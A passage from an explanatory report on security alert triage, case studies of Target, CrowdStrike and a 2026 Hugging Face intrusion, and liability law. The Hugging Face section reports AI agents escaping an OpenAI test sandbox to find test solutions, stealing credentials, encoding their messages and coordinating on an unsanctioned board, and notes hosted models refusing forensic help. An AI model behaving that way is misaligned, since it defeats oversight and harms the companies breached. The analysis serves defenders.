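Removing every known harmless trigger would leave about 5,900 alerts a day, with 31 seconds of staff time for each. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, nine people could properly check about 4.5% of the 13,764 alerts. Software must therefore group or dismiss nearly all of them, or they will go unread. Staff could not, in practice, follow a policy that requires a person to approve every closure.

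Spot checks won't solve the problem either. Suppose software had wrongly closed every alert the router hadn't blocked, including all those from the three successful attacks. A supervisor who checked 300 closed alerts at random would have had about a 96% chance of finding no attack.

A company can get a better check by planting realistic test attacks in the queue, without telling the analysts which they are, and counting how many the software and the analysts catch. Planting 25 varied attacks a month would give 300 in a year. If none were missed, the rule of three would put the miss rate for such attacks below 1%. The tests would also make attacks less rare, which might keep analysts more alert. Kaspersky recommends sending office workers simulated phishing emails for this reason, and sells a product that does so.

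People are more useful for checking drastic responses, because there are far fewer of these to review. If an agent proposed ten disconnections a day and an analyst spent half an hour on each, the work would take five hours a day, which nine people could manage. However, human review delays the response. Mandiant reports that some intruders break in on behalf of a second group, and that in 2025 the median time before the second group had access was 22 seconds. In the Illinois database case, the analyst responded almost three and a half hours after the first alert.

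Automatic isolation at 3:44 would have stopped that server from attacking others for the rest of the night. But scanning alone is weak evidence. Yang and colleagues found 384 other internal addresses that had raised scanning alerts, and the ones they could explain included web crawlers and scanners run by other departments. A stricter rule might isolate a machine only after an extreme number of alerts. The database server set off 1,100 in about four hours, while the average machine set off 0.14. This rule would have isolated the server without waiting for an analyst, but it would have missed the Bitcoin mining, which raised a single alert.

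## Case reports: Target in 2013, CrowdStrike in 2024 and Hugging Face in 2026

In 2013 the American retailer Target had software that could delete malware automatically, but its security team reportedly kept that function off. The software raised alerts, nobody acted on them, and thieves copied the details of about 40 million payment cards. In 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of the computers its product protected. In 2026 AI agents spent a weekend inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while several of the company's detectors produced signals.

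### Target: correct alerts and no response

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft day by day. The committee's majority staff compiled it from press reports and security companies' analyses before Target had finished its forensic examination, so some of the dates come from unnamed investigators.

The thieves reportedly got in through Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that could log in to Target's network for billing and project management. At least two months before the theft, they sent Fazio emails containing malware and stole a valid username and password, like those the thief had in the payroll example. A former Target manager said the company rarely asked small contractors for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

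| Date in 2013 | Intruders | Software and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Enter Target's network | No alert reported |
| 15–28 November | Test card-stealing malware on a few tills | Symantec's antivirus software flags a server around 28 November |
| 30 November | Have infected most tills, and install three versions of a program for moving the data out | FireEye's detection software sends urgent alerts about the same server, and staff do not react |
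| 2–3 December | Update that program twice and start sending data out | FireEye's software sends more alerts, and staff do not react |
| 12 December | Still have access | The US Department of Justice tells Target about the theft |
| 15 December | Lose access | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malware |
| 19 December | | Target announces the theft, a day after the reporter Brian Krebs revealed it |

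The first known alert came about 16 days after the break-in. The malware on the tills was already copying card data, but the stolen data stayed on Target's own servers until 2 December. Isolating the flagged server on 30 November might have prevented the loss, although the intruders still had access and could have tried another route. FireEye's software had also identified the addresses of the outside servers meant to receive the data. Target's executives testified that they knew nothing of the breach until the Department of Justice contacted them.

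The alerts had the generic name "malware.binary". The Senate Commerce Committee's staff suggest that analysts may have taken them for false alarms if the system raised alarms often. The staff give no count of Target's alerts, so nobody can calculate the alerts' precision or tell whether the team ignored a rare warning or was overwhelmed by frequent ones, two problems that need different remedies.

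Repeated alerts didn't help much either. The intruders installed or updated their program five times, but the alerts concerned the same server, so an analyst who had decided that the first was harmless had a reason to decide the same about the rest. If analysts had instead had an independent 50% chance of dismissing each alert, they would have dismissed all five only about 3% of the time.

With automatic deletion turned on, the software wouldn't have needed an analyst to remove the intruders' program. The committee's staff don't explain why Target kept it off, but a company could have sensible reasons. The intruders had disguised their program as a product of BMC Software, a maker of IT management tools. 30 November was also the Saturday after Thanksgiving, in one of the busiest shopping weeks of the year, when deleting a genuine program from a server by mistake could have been expensive.

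Kott's trade-off shows how much the judgement depends on hindsight. Suppose a wrong deletion costs $100,000 in lost sales and the theft cost $100 million. With these invented figures, deletion is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 0.1% chance of being real. In November, however, nobody knew that this alert would lead to an enormous theft. If only one malware infection in 1,000 leads to a theft that large and the rest do little harm, deleting real malware averts an expected loss of about $100,000, and deletion is worthwhile only if the alert has at least a 50% chance of being real. Keeping deletion off can therefore be reasonable, provided somebody answers the alerts quickly.

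### Why more layers did not help Target

The committee's staff analysed the theft with the "kill chain", a model that security staff at the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. It divides an intrusion into seven steps, from research on the victim to the theft itself. An intruder has to complete all seven, so a defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them. The staff listed chances that Target and Fazio missed, such as isolating the payment network and restricting uploads to a list of approved outside servers.

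The model makes the defender's position look strong, but at Target the alerts from different products still depended on the same company to respond. Let d be the chance that software detects any one step and a the chance that the team acts on an intrusion once it has an alert. If the software detects the steps independently, the chance of stopping the intruder is

a × [1 − (1 − d)⁷]

With d = 0.5 and a = 0.2, this is 19.8%. Software that detects 90% of steps raises it only to 20%, whereas a team that acts twice as often doubles it. The exception is a control that works without the team, such as the list of approved servers or automatic deletion.

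Target's chief financial officer testified that the company had firewalls, malware detection, intrusion detection and prevention, and tools to prevent data loss. In September 2013, about two months before the break-in, Target was certified as meeting the payment card industry's security standard, but this was evidently a poor guide to whether staff would act on an alert.

Experts disagreed about how advanced the attack was. A director at the security company McAfee called the malware on the tills "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while an official at the Department of Homeland Security called it "incredibly sophisticated". Their disagreement is less important because Target's security software detected the program that moved the data out.

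### CrowdStrike: one field too many

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, an EDR product. Falcon's sensor, the program installed on each protected computer, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can watch other programs and block malware, including malware that starts early, because the sensor also loads early in start-up. But if software in the kernel reads memory it isn't allowed to access, the whole computer can crash, whereas Windows can close an ordinary program that does the same.

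CrowdStrike tests each new version of the sensor extensively and puts it through Microsoft's certification programme. Intruders' methods change between versions, so the company also sends out small files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour. The sensor reads these files without any change to its own code. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one of these files caused the crash. The rules are separate from the product's AI models.

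The fault dated from February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor added a template for rules about interprocess communication, which is how Windows programs exchange data. The template defined 21 fields for a rule to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. For each field, a rule could contain either a pattern to match or a wildcard, which accepts anything. The first rules all had a wildcard in field 21, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.

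On Friday 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a real pattern in field 21. The next time Windows reported some interprocess communication, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and the computer crashed.

Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) puts the number of affected Windows machines at over 8.5 million. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* gives "more than 8 million" and adds that the machines kept restarting and crashing.

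Recovery took days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of the pre-update level on 24 July, five days after the update, and about 99% on 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the 29 July figure is close to normal. Both figures include sensors that never crashed, so the 97% is not the share of crashed computers that were working again.

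### Why the tests missed the fault

CrowdStrike's automated tests of the template had used 12 cases that staff chose to represent normal use, all with a wildcard in field 21. The stress test used a rule designed to match any value. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked every new rule file, but it compared the file with the definition that wrongly specified 21 values. The new rule matched that definition, so it passed.

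By the exact version of the rule of three, 12 independent tests without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 22%. CrowdStrike's tests weren't independent in the relevant way, because none of them read field 21, so a thousand more of the same kind would also have passed. The company's checks shared a blind spot, as do two detectors that read the same incomplete logs.

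The company's report of 6 August listed these changes:

| Weakness | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The software that builds the sensor did not compare the number of fields with the number of values | It now checks that they match | In use from 27 July |
| The sensor could read beyond the end of the list | It checks the length of the list first | Added 25 July, with a fix for existing versions due by 9 August |
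| Tests left field 21 unread | Tests use a real pattern in every field | Done for all existing templates |
| The Content Validator assumed 21 values | It rejects rules that need more values than the sensor supplies | Due by 19 August |
| Rule files lacked a staged release | Successively larger groups of computers receive each new rule | Release system updated |

CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they receive rule files, and hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code. It said this scenario could not happen again. The claim is believable, since any one of several fixes would prevent it, but it covers only this particular fault.

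The staged release probably matters most because it can catch faults that nobody anticipated. If 1% of the 8.5 million machines had received the file first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have withdrawn it before it reached the rest. A staged release could still miss a rarer fault. If a fault crashed one computer in 10,000, a first group of 1,000 would miss it about 90% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take a group of about 30,000.

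Staging also delays protection, because if the company waits a few hours between groups, the last computers go longer without the new rule. For most rules this delay probably does little harm compared with a mass crash, but it could be very harmful if malware that the rule detects is already spreading. Staff also have to watch for computers that stop reporting, because a crashed one can't send an alert about itself.

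CrowdStrike's software still has access to the Windows kernel. The company wrote that a robust security product needed a kernel driver for at least some functions, and that Windows required significant further work before this could change. It said it would move functions out of the kernel as Windows made this possible.

### Hugging Face: a weekend intrusion by AI agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an OpenAI evaluation of how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Shivam recounts in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that the agents escaped from the test environment and went looking for the test's solutions. They entered Hugging Face's systems through flaws in how it processed datasets.

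The daily counts of recovered actions come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze. They add up to 17,613, the total in Hugging Face's animated replay of the events, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026).

| Date in July 2026 | Recovered actions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | The agents escape from OpenAI's test environment and set up a base outside it |
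| Friday 10 | 1,135 | They mostly gather information |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | They spread through internal systems |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | They use stolen credentials to go further |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | The security team cuts off network access, and the last recovered action follows at 14:14 UTC |
| Thursday 16 | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| Monday 20 | | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible |
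| Monday 27 | | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |

About two-thirds of the actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday. The agents reached sensitive systems but seem to have done limited damage. According to the timeline extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they accessed was test solutions in five datasets. They also read some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its published software, although the agents had obtained the access needed to make them.

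### Two accounts of the detection

The first account of the Hugging Face intrusion, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), credits AI with detecting it. The company wrote that a language model sorts its security telemetry to separate real signals from daily noise. The intrusion was detected when this system linked several signals.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline of 27 July, is less flattering, as others summarise it. According to noze, several layers of the company's defences, including the SIEM, produced signals, but the system didn't raise the alerts' criticality as it should have, and the signals were never combined into a single picture during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports instead that the software linked the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. SANS,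 a security training organisation, adds that each of the early probes fell below the threshold for escalation.

The most likely explanation is that the AI triage found the intrusion, but too late or with too low a priority to bring anyone in over the weekend. Both of Hugging Face's documents support this. The disclosure of Thursday 16 July dates the detection to "earlier this week", and the timeline shows that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. The remedies in the disclosure include paging a responder within minutes of a high-severity signal, "any day of the week", which suggests that the alerts had not reached anyone on Saturday.

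This reading is still an inference. noze and Tech Trenches disagree about whether the software linked the signals in time, and Tech Trenches is unreliable on at least one date, since it places the containment on 16 July, the day of the disclosure. Hugging Face needs better correlation if the software failed to link the signals, but the new paging rule may be enough if the software linked them and nobody noticed.

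Independent weak signals, like the odd-hour login and the burst of file reading in the earlier example, can add up to strong evidence. Suppose the odds of an intrusion start at 1 to 9,999 and each signal multiplies them by only 1.5. One signal leaves the probability below 0.02%, which is too low to justify waking anyone. Twenty signals multiply the odds by about 3,300 and raise the probability to 25%, which easily justifies a phone call.

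The software can do this only if it recognises that the signals belong together. The agents worked from many short-lived computing environments, so their actions had no single obvious source. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was somewhat cautious and was exploring what it could do rather than trying to break things.

Hugging Face argued that volume hid the successful route among thousands of failed attempts. But each failed attempt also gives a detector another chance to raise an alert. If each of 17,613 actions independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of raising an alert, the agents would have triggered about 18 alerts on average, and almost certainly at least one. Volume is therefore a problem mainly for a SOC that judges each alert separately.

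The total is also a poor measure of what the detectors picked up. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs, kept on an outside computing service the agent had used as a base, and matched them with its own records. Some of the actions took place on other companies' systems, where Hugging Face had no detectors. The total may also omit some actions, since it includes only those the company could recover.

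### When hosted models refused to help

At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, one analyst would need about 37 working weeks to reconstruct the intrusion by checking 17,613 actions by hand. Hugging Face used language models for the analysis and says they did in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face first tried to do the analysis with hosted models, which their developers run on their own computers and sell access to. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the timeline lists the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

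Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the evidence outside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident. It also said that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models and was passing the feedback on to the providers.

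The model helped read evidence already in the logs. The agents had encoded much of their communication, and noze reports that a simple search found only 25% of the secrets the company recovered after decoding it. A triage agent that closed an alert after such a search would have missed most of the evidence.

A SOC may also lose access to a hosted model for more ordinary reasons, such as an outage, so preparing a substitute is sensible. SANS argues that a tested model is a better fallback than a procedure for requesting an exception from a provider. But one refusal at one company doesn't show that open-weight models are better at this work. Hugging Face hosts such models, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open source was the fastest way to get these capabilities to defenders.

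### The company that ran the agents

OpenAI could also have noticed the intrusion, since the agents were running in its evaluation. According to the chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after the disclosure on 16 July to ask who was affected. On 19 July it identified an attack on the software through which its agents had escaped. The next day, a week after the last recovered action, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that they were already invalid, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

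OpenAI later attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. In an unpaid outside review, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. The typical agent found an unsanctioned message board and joined the attack. Hugging Face's timeline describes "an autonomous AI agent", and the campaign may have looked like the work of a single agent to the company.

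A first disclosure is useful for warning others, but its explanation of the cause may be wrong. On 20 July, Fortune reported that Delangue believed his company had caught the attack before the humans who started it took over. OpenAI's disclosure the next day showed that no human had been planning to do so.

Besides adding the new paging rule, Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened control over what can run on its internal systems. SANS also recommends decoys, since agents can't easily tell false credentials from real ones. An agent that tries thousands of routes also seems more likely than a cautious human intruder to touch a decoy, though nothing in this case tested that.

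### How the cases fit the six failures

| Case | Closest failure | Other failures involved |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Nobody acts on a correct alert | No reported alert for about two weeks, and malware disguised as a legitimate product |
| CrowdStrike | The machine defender does damage | Crashed computers lose their protection, as if an intruder had disabled it |
| Hugging Face | Nobody acts on a correct alert in time | Encoded messages and weak signals that each fell below the threshold |

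CrowdStrike's case fits the sixth failure only loosely. In the earlier example, the software locked the payroll account because it had misclassified a login. The Falcon sensor crashed before it had classified anything as an intrusion, so a higher alert threshold or a rule requiring human approval for drastic responses wouldn't have helped. A company deciding how much authority to give defensive software should therefore also consider who can change the software and how quickly a change reaches every computer.

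Target and Hugging Face faced different practical problems, although they look alike in the table. Target's alerts were urgent and identified malware on a particular server. At Hugging Face, a person or an automated system first had to recognise that many minor signals belonged to one serious intrusion. Automatic deletion might have worked at Target, but acting automatically on each weak signal at Hugging Face would probably have disrupted a lot of harmless activity.

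The blocked forensic work isn't on the list, because it happened after detection. The block could still make an intrusion worse if investigators took longer to learn which credentials to replace.

A detection rate would not have predicted any of these outcomes. Even in CrowdStrike's case, testers running a standard test of Falcon's detection would have had no reason to include a faulty rule file.

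### What a single case can prove

A case report can prove that a failure is possible and show how it unfolds. CrowdStrike's crash proved that rule files can do harm even though they contain no program code. The details can also show where a remedy would have worked, which in this case included the wildcard that hid the missing value from every test.

Reports are weaker evidence about what would have happened otherwise. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff mostly wrote that Target "could have" disrupted a step in the attack. That caution is fair, because intruders who had access to the network for a month might have replaced a deleted program with a better-disguised one.

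The people who wrote these accounts also had interests. CrowdStrike had customers to reassure. Its description of the crash is fairly easy to trust because Microsoft had published its own analysis of where the fault occurred, but the explanation of why testing missed the fault comes from CrowdStrike alone. In *Written Testimony* to the same Senate committee, Target's chief financial officer, Mulligan (2014), attributed the breach to "a criminal attack on our systems", which is true but leaves out the alerts. The committee's staff had no product to defend, though several of their sources were companies that sell security products.

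Hugging Face's admission that its system had underrated the alerts deserves more trust than the credit it gives its AI triage, because the admission damages its reputation and the credit improves it. noze pointed out in July that no independent forensic examination had confirmed the timeline. Redwood Research's review concentrated on the agents' behaviour and left out OpenAI's investigation and remedies.

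None of the three cases shows how often such failures happen. People study them because they went badly, and rarely write reports about alerts that analysts handled correctly. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many urgent alerts Target's staff answered, how many rule files CrowdStrike released without trouble, and how many intrusions Hugging Face's system caught in time.

Even that information would leave the crash rate very uncertain. Suppose a company had released 5,000 rule files and one had caused a mass crash. The estimated rate would be one crash per 5,000 releases, but with a single event the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 200,000 to one in 900. A customer receiving 500 files a year could expect a crash anywhere from about once every 400 years to about once every two years.

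## Who answers when detection fails: contracts, courts and law

None of those case reports settles who should pay. At least seven parties can contribute to a failed detection: the intruder, the software vendor, the supplier of any AI model in the software, the managed security provider (an outside company that runs a SOC for its customers), the organisation that deployed the software, its directors, and the analyst on duty.

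A party is causally responsible if the loss would not have happened without something it did or failed to do. All seven parties may meet that test. Moral responsibility also requires that the party could have known better and acted otherwise. Legal responsibility means that a court or regulator can make the party pay, or punish it. A party often has one kind of responsibility without another. An employer may owe damages for an employee's mistake even when the employer is not to blame, and a contract may reduce what a careless vendor owes to almost nothing.

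### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described why it is hard to place blame when software causes harm. One barrier is the problem of "many hands". When a large group builds a system, each member's share may look too small or too innocent to deserve blame. Another is the habit of blaming the computer, which ends the inquiry before anyone asks who chose or tested the program. Nissenbaum also objected that software companies claimed ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. Her remedies included clearer standards of care and strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm from a defect even if the producer was not careless.

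In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the ordinary rule that people are responsible for a machine only if they have some control over it, which requires knowing roughly what it will do. A machine that learns may follow rules that neither its maker nor its operator wrote or can predict. Matthias argued that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for what such a machine does, which leaves nobody to hold responsible.

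His argument depends on whether people must be able to predict each error to be responsible for it, or only know that errors will happen. The payroll company can't tell which real alerts its AI triage agent will close, but if tests show that it closes 3% of them, the company knows that some intruders will get through. It accepted that risk when it switched the agent on. Deborah Johnson replied along these lines in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), arguing that a responsibility gap is not inevitable because people decide which technologies to adopt and who answers for them. In a SOC, whoever deployed the agent, let it close alerts and set its threshold would therefore remain answerable for the results.

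The reply is persuasive when the deployer could have measured the error rate. It is weaker if the vendor replaces the underlying model without telling its customers. The deployer has then tested a different agent from the one it is running, and the vendor bears more of the responsibility.

Blame that falls on the wrong person is worse than a gap in responsibility. *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. An analyst who has an average of 13 seconds to approve each of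 an agent's closures, as at the Illinois centre, is in much the same position.

### What vendors promise and what they cap

In its standard terms, CrowdStrike "does not guarantee or warrant" that it will find all of a customer's threats, and the customer agrees not to hold it responsible for those it misses. The terms also limit damages, in most circumstances, to the fees for the product concerned. Large customers can negotiate different terms, but both kinds of clause are common in the industry.

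A vendor can reasonably refuse to promise complete detection, since no product achieves it. But the clause applies equally to misses by well-made detectors and neglected ones.

The case for capping a vendor's damages is that one fault can hit every customer at once. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers who each pay $50,000 a year, and a faulty update costs each of them $500,000. The total loss is $500 million, ten times the vendor's annual revenue, so without a cap the vendor might go bankrupt before paying most of them. If damages are capped at a year's fees, it owes at most $50 million.

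The cap also weakens the vendor's reason to prevent the fault. If the chance of such an update is 10% a year, a testing programme that halves it saves customers $25 million a year on average but saves the vendor only $2.5 million in damages. A programme costing $10 million would be worthwhile overall, but the vendor would lose money on it if lower damages were its only gain.

Damage to a vendor's reputation fills part of that gap after a highly public failure. CrowdStrike's share price fell 32% in the 11 days after the outage, erasing $25 billion of market value, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). A missed intrusion at one customer rarely becomes public in enough detail to move a share price, so the cap matters more in those cases.

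### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines says the 2024 outage cost it about $500 million. According to *Commitments and Contingencies*, CrowdStrike's own litigation disclosure, Delta sued the company in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024, and its claims include computer trespass.

Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on 16 May 2025 that Delta could pursue much of its suit against CrowdStrike. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that Delta may try to prove gross negligence, a far more serious lack of care than an ordinary mistake. The judge pointed to Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. She also let the trespass claim proceed but dismissed claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles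 most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presents the same ruling as a defeat for the airline.

The difference between ordinary and gross negligence could be worth several hundred million dollars to Delta. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told Transportation Today that the contract would cap any surviving claims in the single-digit millions. If Delta recovered $5 million, that would be 1% of the $500 million it says it lost. But Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence, so proving it could remove the cap.

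The ruling established only that Delta's allegations, if true, could support a claim. The case was still pending in January 2026, and no court had yet decided whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft both say Delta turned down their help. If Delta did so and part of its loss was avoidable, any damages could be reduced.

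People without a contract with CrowdStrike have done worse in court. In June 2025 Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Texas, dismissed a suit by airline passengers because a federal statute on airline deregulation overrode their claims. The passengers appealed. In January 2026 he also dismissed a suit by shareholders who said CrowdStrike had concealed inadequate testing. Reuters reports that he found two questionable statements about federal security requirements but no strong inference of intent to defraud. He allowed the shareholders to amend their complaint.

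Passengers had more success against Delta, the organisation that deployed the software. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a federal judge let them pursue some previously dismissed claims.

### Two suits against Trustwave

The security company Trustwave has faced two suits over failures to stop intrusions. In the first, which followed the Target theft, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued Target and Trustwave in Chicago on 24 March 2014. They wanted at least $5 million for the cost of replacing stolen cards, according to American Banker's *Green Bank Withdraws Suit Against Trustwave, Target*. Trustwave had certified Target under the payment card industry's standard. The banks claimed that it also monitored Target's systems and had "failed to live up to its promises" (quoted in Hemenway, 2014, *Banks withdraw suit against Trustwave,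 Target*).

Trustwave's chief executive, Robert McCullen, denied the central allegation. SC Magazine's *Trustwave responds to Target breach lawsuit, bank drops out* quotes him as saying that Trustwave "did not monitor Target's network". Both banks withdrew without prejudice about a week after filing, which left them free to sue again. Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave* says they gave no reason. No court ever ruled on whether an assessor or monitor owes anything to a customer's banks. The episode shows that outsiders may know little about who was monitoring a network.

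The second suit came closer to testing liability for a missed intrusion. Affinity Gaming, which ran eleven casinos, hired Trustwave in October 2013 to investigate a theft of card data. Trustwave reported that it had contained the breach. Affinity later found that its systems were still compromised and hired Mandiant, which concluded that Trustwave's work had been "woefully inadequate", according to the complaint quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2016). Trustwave disputed the allegations. The alleged failure was by human investigators, but software would raise similar legal questions.

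In September 2016, Judge Gloria Navarro of the US District Court for the District of Nevada ruled on the claims in *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc*.

| Claim | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | Affinity described a contract, a failure to perform it and a loss |
| Fraud, including fraud to obtain the contract | Continues | Affinity gave specific statements that it said were false |
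| Deceptive trade practices | Continues | Viable if Nevada law turns out to apply |
| Gross negligence | Dismissed | No duty apart from the contract, and no allegation that the harm was foreseeable |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Dismissed | Missing elements, and barred by Delaware's economic loss rule |

The economic loss rule generally stops a claimant from suing for negligence when the only harm is financial. If a negligent electrician burns down a shop, the owner can sue for the damage to the building. A customer whose detector misses an intruder has usually lost only money, so the courts limit it to a claim under its contract, including any cap on liability. Fraud is an exception, so vendors have reason to be careful about statements such as "the breach is contained".

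The judge dismissed both negligence claims without prejudice, and Mealey's (2016) reports that Affinity filed an amended complaint that October. Law360's *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc* lists no coverage after the September ruling, so the outcome is unclear. Before that ruling, the lawyer Mark Francis had suggested that a decision on when a failure to detect becomes negligence or fraud could have major effects on the security industry. The order does not decide that question, because it assumes Affinity's account is true.

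### Why a miss is harder to prove than a crash

A company that sues over a harmful update can point to the file that crashed its computers, which would otherwise have kept working. If it sues over a missed intrusion instead, it has to show that a reasonable detector would have caught the intruder and that doing so would have prevented the loss.

Let d be the chance that a reasonable detector would have raised an alert, and r the chance that the company would then have stopped the intruder in time. Civil courts in the United States usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so the claimant needs

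d × r > 0.5

If d is 0.7 and r is 0.6, the product is 0.42 and the claim fails, even if the vendor was careless. A SOC that often leaves alerts unread has a low r, which helps the vendor.

One miss is also weak evidence of a defect. Suppose sound detectors miss 20% of intrusions, badly neglected ones miss 60%, and 5% of products are badly neglected. A miss triples the odds that this product is badly neglected, but raises the probability only from 5% to about 14%. For stronger evidence, the claimant might replay the recorded intrusion through rival products as they were at the time, or obtain the vendor's internal test results. A replay may be impossible if the intruder wiped the logs.

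Reasonable care is a further obstacle. American courts sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

B < P × L

Trying an update on one computer takes almost no effort, so B, the burden of the precaution, is tiny. But a precaution that would have caught one inconspicuous login, such as a much lower alert threshold, might add thousands of false alarms a month at every customer. The vendor can plausibly argue that this burden would have outweighed the losses prevented.

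An ignored alert is easier to prove than a miss, because the defendant's own software recorded the warning. In December 2014 a federal judge in Minnesota let a group of banks pursue a negligence claim against Target, citing allegations that the company had disabled some security features and failed to heed warning signs. Target later agreed to pay banks and credit unions about $39 million. A company with a poor detector may therefore leave less evidence against itself than one that ignores a good detector's alerts. This creates a troubling incentive to avoid good detection, which is one reason for rules that require monitoring and logging.

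### European Union law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if nobody proves it was careless, and it cannot exclude that liability by contract. A supplier whose AI model is a defective component of another manufacturer's product can also be liable.

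One provision that seems written for detectors covers products whose very purpose is to prevent damage. In judging whether such a product is defective, a court must take into account its failure to prevent damage. A smoke alarm that fails to sound during a fire is a comparable case. Courts may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. They may also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, which would help a claimant more with a crash than with a miss that nobody noticed for months.

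However, the directive leaves out most of the losses that failed detection causes. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. Pure financial loss and breaches of privacy don't qualify on their own. Delta could not use the directive to recover its $500 million. A patient injured because a defective update crashed a hospital's computers might have a claim, even though the hospital would not.

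The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, regulates products before anyone suffers a loss. It lists intrusion detection and prevention systems as "important" products of class II, so manufacturers must either have them assessed by an outside body or obtain an approved European certificate. Antivirus software and SIEM systems belong to class I, where manufacturers can assess their own products if they fully apply the recognised standards. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

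This act's requirements concern a product's own security, such as known vulnerabilities, safe default settings and updates. They set no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate, so a buyer can't tell from a certificate how many intrusions the product catches. The requirements still matter in court, because breaching mandatory safety requirements can lead to a presumption of defect under the Product Liability Directive.

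The EU's NIS2 Directive (2022) covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and food, as well as managed security providers. Their management bodies must approve the measures against cyber risk, oversee them and take training, and member states must make it possible to hold those bodies liable for infringements. A board that buys a triage agent still has these duties. The details depend on each member state's law.

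The AI Act (2024) treats AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but a recital, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. An AI agent that triages security alerts at a power company is therefore probably exempt from the duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight and a declaration of accuracy. Software that also controls the power supply or evaluates how employees behave at work could still be high-risk, because it is not intended solely for cybersecurity.

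### American law and cyber insurance

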